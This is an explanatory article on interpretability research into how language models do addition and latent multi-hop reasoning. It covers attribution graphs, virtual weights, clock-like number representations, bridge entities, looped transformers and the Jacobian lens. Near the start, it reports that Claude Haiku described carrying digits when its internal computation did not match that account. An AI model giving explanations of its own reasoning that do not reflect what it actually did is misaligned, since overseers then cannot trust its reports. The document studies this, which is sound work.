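Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either operand had the opposite effect, weakening the size path but not the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, Haiku's predictions spread over a range of about 5 numbers, as we would expect if the remaining paths carried only the approximate sum.

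### Haiku's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and then added the tens. Yet when they drew a graph for the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as in the shorter prompt.

They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process that didn't have to match them. The evidence against carrying is not conclusive, since the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have missed a feature for it. The suppression results are also inconclusive, because both wrong answers are possible with a carried 1. 9 + 9 = 18 leads to 98, and any two digits that add up to 11 lead to 91.

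*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to carry when trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model uses each space to represent the carry into the next digit. The paper contrasts this model with large pretrained models, whose training data never required them to carry systematically.

### The same feature in tables and citations

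The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in text that contains no sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active just before the measurement's end minute, 45.

Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. To predict this year, Haiku needs the journal's rough founding date and has to add the volume number. The graph for this citation contains five recognisable features from the simple sums. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with "_9 + _9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This result is stronger evidence that Haiku reuses the feature than the feature's activity alone. We don't know how Haiku detects that a citation requires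 addition.

Sometimes the sum is only a step towards the answer. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features promote the output "9". They also activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication, if other features indicate an expression of this type. A later section covers a longer example, (4+17)*2+7.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To see how features interact in general, Ameisen and colleagues use virtual weights, which depend only on the CLT's learned weights. The virtual weight from a source feature s to a target feature t is

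V(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ e(t)

where d(s,ℓ) and e(t) again stand for what s writes and what t reads. Multiplying V by the strength of s gives the part of their edge that stays in the residual stream at one position. Attention adds the rest, and this part varies from prompt to prompt.

The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. If two features are never active on the same text, even a large weight between them has no effect on the model. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" feature connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

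Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. A considerable share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. Some of these connections may matter on rare text that the sample missed.

Their correction is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a(t)a(s)] / E[a(t)]

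Here a(s) and a(t) are the strengths of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average strength of the source, weighting each token by the strength of the target.

Suppose the target has strength 1 on 10 tokens out of 1,000. Source A has a virtual weight of 0.5 and is active with strength 3 on 8 of those 10 tokens. Source B has a virtual weight of 2 but is never active when the target is. For A, the fraction is 0.024 / 0.01 = 2.4, so its TWERA is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. B's TWERA is 0. Ranking by virtual weight puts B first, although only A affects the target.

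With this ranking, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. But TWERA can also have the unintended effect of ranking a tiny virtual weight highly because the two features are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly. If a source feature reliably switches the target off, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is 0 even though the connection is very important.

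For addition, a simpler solution is to look only at features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the virtual weights between these features make sense without correction. Add features connect to lookup table features, which connect to sum features, and a feature for saying a number ending in 5 gets input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The layout found for 36+59 therefore applies to other sums too. But these are the CLT's weights, so they can't show whether Haiku itself takes the same steps.

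### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had found similar patterns without transcoders in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which studied single MLP neurons in four open models, mainly Llama3-8B. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough to get most arithmetic right. They plotted each neuron's activity against the operands and found that 91 per cent of the most important neurons followed a simple rule, such as being active when the result lies between 150 and 180.

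The researchers called this a bag of heuristics. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and together the neurons give the correct answer the highest score. To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on sums covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, a larger drop than on other sums.

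Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

Ameisen and colleagues think their result broadly agrees with this, and add that the heuristics form a graph. Simple rules about the operands feed into more precise rules about the sum, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition, because the graph has a definite order but no step produces the answer alone.

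### Numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They found that the activations for a number a are close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100, which makes nine terms altogether. For each period T, the cosine and sine give the position of a hand on a clock that completes a turn every T numbers. With the straight-line term a, the shape is a kind of helix.

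The model can add two numbers by adding their angles. On the clock with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Their sum is 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand at 0.5, so the last digit is 5. On the clock with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95. If the model can read this clock only to within a few numbers, it still gets the approximate sum, and the other clock supplies the last digit. This combination resembles the two kinds of path in Haiku.

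Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving the models the wrong first number and then inserting activations for the right one. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the real activations raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34. The fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and an approximation built from the directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. GPT-J evidently uses most of what the helix describes.

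They also traced the steps through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into the answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

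which require multiplication, whereas the input to an ordinary neuron is a sum. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round like a clock. The paper tests whether each neuron's input is one wave for the first operand plus one wave for the second. Such an input obeys the parallelogram constraint exactly, so any multiplication has to come from the neuron's nonlinearity and from combining neurons.

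The clock and the heuristics can describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity is also periodic, repeating every 10. But Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues found important features that are not periodic, such as those for numbers starting with 9 or 95.

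Finding waves also isn't enough to show how a model adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that waves occur in the number representations of very different language models, but that other aspects of these representations depend on the data, architecture and training method. In models trained only on addition, whether waves emerge at all depends on how the text is split into tokens.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

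In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding the missing step. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle of months, although earlier work had shown that models represent the months in a circle.

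To establish this, they found a small set of directions that carries the result, and copied the activations along those directions from the August question into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month. When they copied from 6+8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". The number 14 appears in neither the August question nor its answer, so it is an intermediate concept in the same sense as Texas.

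The model could compute the right sum and still give the wrong month. The swap revealed the correct sum for 63 per cent of the months questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, where the sum is 30.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The neurons in each group jointly write the direction of the sum on that group's clock. Switching off the two neurons for odd and even sums made the model more likely to answer with a neighbouring number.

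Llama's neurons have an advantage over GPT-J's. Each multiplies two readings of the residual stream, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function called SiLU. An invented example shows how this gets around the parallelogram constraint. Suppose the first reading is 1 if the first operand is 1 and −1 if it is 2, and the second reading is 1 if the second operand is 4 and −1 if it is 3. SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27.

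| Sum | First reading after SiLU | Second reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+4 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2+3 | −0.27 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1+3 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.73 |
| 2+4 | −0.27 | 1 | −0.27 |

The product is positive only for the two sums that equal 5. A transcoder feature can't do this because it has a threshold but no second reading to multiply by. A transcoder for Llama might therefore need lookup table features for something the model does in a single neuron.

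In questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons take one operand in each reading, as in the example. In ordinary sums, all 28 mix the two operands in both readings, so even here the trigonometric identity does not exactly describe what each neuron does. Feucht and colleagues leave open how the model turns 14 into February and whether other models add the same way.

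## Whether the intermediate concept comes before the answer in two-hop questions

The Dallas graph traced a path through the intermediate concept "Texas" in a single prompt. To test whether models usually reach their answers this way, researchers use sets of two-hop questions, which need two facts joined by an intermediate concept, known in papers on such questions as the bridge entity.

The simplest hypothesis is that early layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to look up the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write a question with k hops as a chain,

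e₁ = r₀(e₀), e₂ = r₁(e₁), …, eₖ = rₖ₋₁(eₖ₋₁)

where e₀ is the subject named in the question, each r is a relation, and eₖ is the answer. In the Dallas question, e₀ is Dallas, r₀ is "the state containing", e₁ is Texas, r₁ is "the capital of", and e₂ is Austin. Longer questions have several bridge entities. If each group of layers applies one relation, e₁ should appear at an earlier layer than e₂, e₂ at an earlier layer than e₃, and so on.

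### Second steps that start too late

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested whether models recall the bridge entity and whether they then use it. These need separate tests because a model can do one without the other, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024), by Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, proposed a reason the second step fails even when the first succeeds. Suppose layers 10 to 14 of a model store state capitals, but the model infers Texas only at layer 18. By then, the layers that could have turned Texas into Austin have already run, and they don't run again for that token.

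To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activations from late layers back into earlier ones, a method called back-patching. In the example, copying the state of layer 18 into layer 8 makes Texas available to layers 10 to 14. With back-patching, the models correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong.

That result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the copied activations contain more than the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues suggest that back-patching works by making the answer itself easier to recall in early layers. Removing the Texas direction from the copied activations could help distinguish the two explanations. If back-patching helps by supplying Texas to the early layers, it should then stop helping.

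### An answer that appears before its bridge

Liu and colleagues tested the expected order in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using two-, three- and four-hop questions from a public test set, MQuAKE. MQuAKE also includes a separate question for each fact, so they could count how often a model gets every fact right but still fails the full question. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Hops | GPT-J failures | Llama 3 failures |
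|---|---|---|
| 2 | 298 of 531 (56%) | 420 of 1,029 (41%) |
| 3 | 366 of 499 (73%) | 477 of 807 (59%) |
| 4 | 178 of 220 (81%) | 397 of 672 (59%) |

To find the depth of each concept, they used a method called Patchscopes on the questions the models answered correctly. Patchscopes takes the activation from one layer at one token of the question and inserts it into a different prompt, in place of a placeholder x. This prompt lists names with descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with x. If the model's continuation of the prompt mentions Texas, the method counts Texas as readable at the layer the activation came from.

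The researchers recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each concept, both at the last token of the subject's name and at the last token of the question. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the subject, with the final answer, read at the end of the question.

| Hops | GPT-J, bridge | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, bridge | Llama 3, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
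| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

When Llama 3 answered four-hop questions, the answer became readable on average more than a layer before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The averages show it only in that case. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer for every length of question.

Results for individual questions give more support. Where both concepts were readable in Llama 3, the answer came strictly earlier in 37 per cent of two-hop, 46 per cent of three-hop and 70 per cent of four-hop questions. However, the four-hop figure covers only 116 of the 275 four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly.

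### Readable, computed and used

The step-by-step hypothesis is about the layers where the model computes and uses a concept, whereas Patchscopes measures the layer where the concept becomes readable. These three layers can differ. For example, a model might compute Texas at layer 5 in a form that Patchscopes can't decode until layer 8, and the model might not use it until layer 12.

Patchscopes can also detect a concept too early, because the model keeps computing after the activation is inserted. If an activation represents only Dallas, the model might still describe it as "a city in Texas". The method would then count Texas as readable, even though the model inferred Texas while writing the description. This could make a bridge entity seem to appear at the subject earlier than it does, and a similar error could occur with the answer at the end of the question.

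Chance matches are another problem. Liu and colleagues note that activations from early layers can produce almost random text, which often contains common names such as countries and cities. They read each question three times, and searching for the earliest success makes an accidental match more likely. If each reading independently had a 5 per cent chance of naming the answer by accident, the probability of at least one accidental match in three readings at each of four layers would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

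To reduce this noise, the researchers removed the 90 per cent of continuations least similar to the question. The inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 when they applied the cut-off to the whole data set, and to 0.78 when they applied it to each question separately. A related but wrong guess could still pass such a filter, so it would help to know how often an equally common wrong answer appears in the same readings.

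Even if the readings are right, the model could still reach the answer step by step. An answer present at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that the model first computes at layer 5, but the model may compute the answer again later from the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues found that the answer became much more readable at the last token in deep layers, as we would expect if a slower route delivered it there.

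### Testing whether the early answer matters

To measure use, Liu and colleagues compared three runs of each question. In the first, a normal run, they recorded the probability of the correct answer. In the second, they added random noise to the embedding of the subject, so that the model no longer received a clear "Dallas". In the third, they repeated the normal run but replaced the activation at one position and layer with its value from the noisy run, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. They did this at the subject and at each of the last five tokens.

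In GPT-J, replacing activations in early layers had a larger effect at the last tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the effect was much smaller at the last tokens than at the subject. It was in Llama 3, though, that the answer was readable unusually early at the last token. So the evidence that an answer appears early and the evidence that early layers matter at the last tokens come mostly from different models.

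The intervention also replaces everything that the noise changed at that position, not just any representation of the answer. If an attention head had copied "Dallas" to the end of the question by layer 3, the replacement would destroy the copy and lower the probability of Austin, even if nothing at that layer represented Austin. A more precise test would remove only the direction that represents the answer.

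Liu and colleagues explain their results as a mixture of routes. In their account, the MLPs in early layers recall many related facts at once, and attention in deep layers extracts the ones that fit the question. The answer can therefore come from a chain of steps or from a direct association, which they compare to intuition. Leaving out all other routes, the probability of a correct answer is

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) × p₁p₂…pₖ + P(direct) × q

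where each p is the chance that one step succeeds and q is the chance that the direct association gives the right answer. Suppose that a model uses the chain 80 per cent of the time and the direct route 20 per cent of the time, with q = 0.3. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the direct route supplies 8 per cent of the correct answers to two-hop questions and 10 per cent for four hops. If each step succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, these shares are 13 and 24 per cent. This matches the researchers' claim that direct associations matter more in weaker models and longer questions.

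The Dallas graph also had both a chain and a direct link, so a mixture of the two is plausible. But this explanation is hard to refute, because it allows the bridge entity and the answer to appear in either order. Liu and colleagues describe the role of the intuition-like signal as a hypothesis, and they did not test any large models.

Researchers can also study how a model uses the bridge entity by looking for what carries it to where it is needed. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes attention heads that carry the bridge entity, once the model has resolved it, into the final answer. The study covers questions that multilingual models answer correctly in several languages. Patching one layer at a time traced the reasoning signal shared between languages to attention rather than to the MLPs. Some of the heads carry the bridge entity in every language, while others are specific to one.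 In any route through such a head, the bridge entity comes before the answer, though the model may also reach the answer by other routes.

### A model trained on invented facts

It is hard to know why a commercial model fails to combine two facts, because we don't know how often it saw them together in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. These facts involve 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, which gives 40,000 facts.

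Every entity and relation is a single token. A question about one fact has the form "e₁ r₁", and its answer is e₂. A two-hop question has the form "e₁ r₁ r₂". Its answer is e₃, and e₂ is the bridge entity.

The model learned all 40,000 facts individually. It also practised 273,600 two-hop questions built from 38,000 of those facts, which we can call practised facts. The other 2,000, which we can call isolated facts, never appeared in a two-hop question during training. The researchers then tested the model on new combinations of facts.

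| Fact for the first step | Fact for the second step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% |

The model first memorised the practice questions, then learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, and much later learned to use isolated facts in the first step. It still had not learned to use them in the second step after 3.5 million training steps.

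By layer 5, the logit lens shows the bridge entity with high probability at the first relation token, r₁. From layer 6 on, the answer becomes more probable at the second relation token, r₂. The step-by-step hypothesis predicts this order. In the memorisation stage, by contrast, the answer is already becoming probable before the bridge entity has clearly formed, so an answer that comes before its bridge is a sign of memorisation here.

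The format of the questions makes the first step easy. At r₁, the input so far is only "e₁ r₁", the same as in a question about a single fact. Attention doesn't use later tokens, so the model does the same computation in both cases and will produce the bridge entity if it has learned that fact individually. The first step can be harder in ordinary-language questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas", which mentions the second relation first.

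### Replacing one bridge entity with another copy of itself

A model may not use the bridge entity even when it can be read from the activations, so Zhang and colleagues intervened on it. In a two-hop question, they replaced the layer-5 activation at r₁ with one from a different fact that led to the same entity. This is like inserting the Texas activation from a question about Houston into the question about Dallas. The answer should stay the same if the model represents Texas the same way in both.

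Early in training, the replacement usually stopped the model from answering correctly. Later, activations from practised facts began to work as replacements, at about the time the model could answer new combinations of these facts. Activations from isolated facts began to work later still, as accuracy rose on questions with an isolated fact in the first step. The model seems able to combine facts once it represents an entity consistently, whichever fact led to it.

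Two controls make this more convincing. Replacing the activation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that position. The researchers also took the activation at the second relation token from another question with a different answer, so the model couldn't use an answer already stored there.

### Why a learned fact can be in the wrong layers

The failures come from where the model stores its facts. When it answers a question about one fact, "e₂ r₂", the lower layers retrieve e₃ by layer 5, and the upper layers only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity isn't ready until layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for practised facts. Isolated facts are stored in the lower layers, which have already run by then.

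Zhang and colleagues checked this by blocking attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, accuracy fell sharply when they blocked attention from the relation to the entity in the lower layers, but not much when they blocked it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

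They also tried to predict the final layer's activations from those at layer 5 with a single matrix. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions. This is further evidence that the upper layers do little more than convert an existing answer for single facts, but still have to find the answer for two-hop questions.

To repair the model, Zhang and colleagues taught the isolated facts directly to the upper layers. They trained layers 6 to 8 to answer questions about these facts, using layer-5 activations for the entity and relation instead of ordinary tokens. The training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy improved substantially on two-hop questions that needed an isolated fact in the second step. This is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked those facts.

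### What the two steps have to share

Another solution is to run the same layers twice. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back in as its input. Zhang and colleagues used a block of four layers, so the looped model still performs eight layers of computation, but each fact it stores is available in both passes.

The second pass can use those facts only if the bridge entity is represented in a form that the first layers can process. To test this, the researchers compared the bridge entity's activation at layer 5 with its activation at layer 1 when it appears as an ordinary input token. The cosine similarity was −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. For the second relation, the similarities were 0.31 and 0.85.

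With looping, the model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions when either the first or the second fact was isolated, and 84 per cent when both were. A separate comparison in the paper gives lower figures for looping, 80 per cent when the first fact was isolated and 60 per cent when both were. In tests on real facts in ordinary language, a looped model answered 79 per cent correctly when only the second fact was isolated and 66 per cent when both were.

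The two steps therefore have to share both knowledge and format. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper half of a model on ordinary token embeddings for all the facts, which gave it the knowledge without sharing any weights. Accuracy with an isolated second fact rose to nearly 100 per cent, but accuracy with an isolated first fact fell to about 6 per cent, from over 80 per cent in the standard model. They suspect that the extra training interfered with the consistent format of the bridge entity. Training the two halves on single facts separately raised accuracy with an isolated first fact to 25 per cent, still far below that of the looped model.

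These results support the idea behind *Hopping Too Late*. Back-patching works much like a second pass through the early layers, so it should help if those layers contain the missing fact, but only if they can also use the copied activation. In the standard eight-layer model, the formats at layers 1 and 5 have almost nothing in common. Back-patching worked in some large models, so their formats may differ less between layers.

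If each step needs its own layers and its own copy of the facts, longer questions should be harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on questions with two to four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the training data they needed grew exponentially. Starting with easier questions reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it.

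Evidence from larger models is similar but less detailed. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Real facts may be easier to use because they appeared in many contexts during training and are stored in more layers. If larger models behave like the eight-layer model, an invented fact should cause more failures in the second step than in the first.

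### Keeping shortcuts out of the test

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that a model took two steps. The subject and the answer may have appeared in the same training text, or the model may have defaulted to a common answer. For example, a model that always answers "the United States" will be right on many questions that ask for a country.

Invented facts avoid both problems, but the results above suggest that models handle them differently from real ones. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) used real facts but excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80 per cent of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5 per cent when it was a year. A test set in which many bridge entities are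 countries could therefore make models look much better at combining facts than they are.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used questions that link unrelated facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts probably mention Tesla and radon together for this reason.

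Greenblatt also chose question types whose answers and intermediate values vary enough that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. He left out descriptions that are practically names, such as "the 17th US president", because they make a question one step shorter than it seems.

### How many steps current models can take

The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. In some tests, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

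| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 60% | 18% → 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% → 31% | 5% → 7% |

The older GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of two-hop questions right and 3.9 per cent of three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge can't explain most of the failures, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It got 99.7 per cent of the single facts right, and 96.8 per cent of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Yet it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately.

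The figures for Gemini are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. He estimates a slightly less than 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the results.

Filler tokens add positions but no layers. Because the filler is fixed, it can't carry information from a late layer back to an early one, so the longest possible chain of steps stays the same. The extra positions may instead let the model attempt the same steps in more places in parallel.

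Accuracy depends more on whether the model must look up facts in sequence than on how many facts it needs. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, which a model can recall in parallel, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89 per cent of the time and Opus 4.5 about 86 per cent. When he asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, their accuracy fell to 36 and 7 per cent respectively. The two tests used slightly different selections of facts, but the main change was the extra lookup after the addition. Similarly, in the study by Feucht and colleagues, Llama often computed the right sum but named the wrong month.

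Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table of the possible values for each step and repeated the tables and the question several times. It answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 per cent of four-hop questions. He points out that matching text in a table is a simpler task. But we would also expect this result if models often store facts in the wrong layers, because attention can read a table in the prompt at any layer.

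Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions he wrote. He estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops and Sol two or three. One group of questions involves a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The questions identify the city in increasingly indirect ways.

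| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 or 50 times, so it is weak evidence about other questions of the same length. Subramani calls the test less systematic than other measurements. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the runs, and he doubts that Astra had seen the questions before because he had just made up many of them.

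According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Astra is a looped transformer. Subramani suggests looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, which is how looping helped Zhang and colleagues' models. But Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, not recurrence. Comparing two models that differ only in looping would be a better test. Subramani also thinks Astra may have answered some questions without taking every step, which accuracy alone can't rule out.

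## Swapping a spider for an ant inside the model

Replacing an intermediate concept partway through a run can show whether the model went through that concept to reach its answer, which accuracy can't show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to do this without a transcoder, using one direction for each word. Its main example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes it with "8", although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

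### Reading a layer by its average effect

The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities, like the one Olah used to test transcoders. Here it records how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The J-lens averages many such tables:

J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

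E is the average over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. This gives one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, we multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual output map:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the layer normalisation that comes before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If "spider" is near the top, activations like this one tend to make the model more likely to write "spider", now or later in the text.

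Averaging removes the particular use that one prompt makes of a concept. In the prompt about legs, strengthening the model's representation of a spider mainly raises the score of "8". This table gives invented effects of the same change in three contexts:

| Context | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the animal's legs | 0.5 | 3 |
| Question about the animal's name | 4 | 0 |
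| Story set in a garden | 1.5 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

If we looked only at the question about legs, we would label this direction "8". Averaged over a sample of 1,000 prompts, its label would be "spider", and its effect on "8" would nearly vanish because hardly any of the prompts would be about legs. The J-lens uses this average, so it gives a direction the same label everywhere. Attribution graphs use the sensitivities for a single prompt, so they can show what a feature does in that prompt.

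The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens also gives readable results in earlier layers where the logit lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues find the logit lens useful and say it captures much of the same structure.

The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but each matrix is trained to match the model's final predictions, so training favors anything that predicts the answer. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of that step.

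The J-lens also avoids a problem with Patchscopes, which has the model write about an activation and may let it infer new facts as it writes. A milder version of the problem remains. If a representation of Dallas makes "Texas" more likely in many contexts, the J-lens's average includes this effect, so the lens may list "Texas" before the model has inferred the state. A readout is therefore only a first hint, as with the other lenses.

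### A small part of each activation

The J-lens also gives each token a direction, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J(ℓ). Moving an activation along the "spider" vector raises the average score of "spider" faster than any other change of the same size.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so we could probably build any activation by combining enough J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as everything that can be built from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. An activation's J-space component is the closest point to it in the J-space.

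The researchers got the limit of 25 by rebuilding activations one J-lens vector at a time and comparing the improvement with what random directions achieve. In the middle layers, after about 25 vectors, adding another typically helped no more than adding a random direction. Together, those vectors accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

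Gurnee and colleagues give layers as percentages of the model's depth. Readouts are mostly noise until about 38 per cent, and from about 92 per cent they mainly show the token the model is about to write. Intermediate concepts appear in the layers between.

### Exchanging two coordinates

To replace spider with ant, the researchers calculate how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the "spider" and "ant" vectors. Then

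c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds the two amounts c that come closest to rebuilding h. σ swaps them, and h′ is the new activation.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the "spider" vector is (1, 0), the "ant" vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.3, 0.4).

First, we find the amounts of spider and ant. Only the "ant" vector contributes to the second number, so 0.8 times the amount of ant is 0.4, which makes that amount 0.5. That accounts for 0.3 of the first number and leaves 2 for spider.

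Next, we exchange them, which gives 0.5 of spider and 2 of ant.

Finally, we rebuild the activation as 0.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.7, 1.6).

How we calculate the amounts matters because the two vectors overlap, as the vectors for similar animals probably do. If we measured how far the original activation points along the "ant" vector, we would get 2.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.7. This would overstate the amount of ant, because most of the 1.7 comes from spider. In a real model, the stream has many more dimensions, and the swap leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

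When Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, Sonnet's most likely answer changed from "8" to "6". Researchers have less to choose in this method than in the swap of Texas for California in Haiku, because the activation determines how much of each concept to put in. But a single result like this could be luck. All insects have six legs, so "6" is a plausible next answer if the swap only made "8" less likely.

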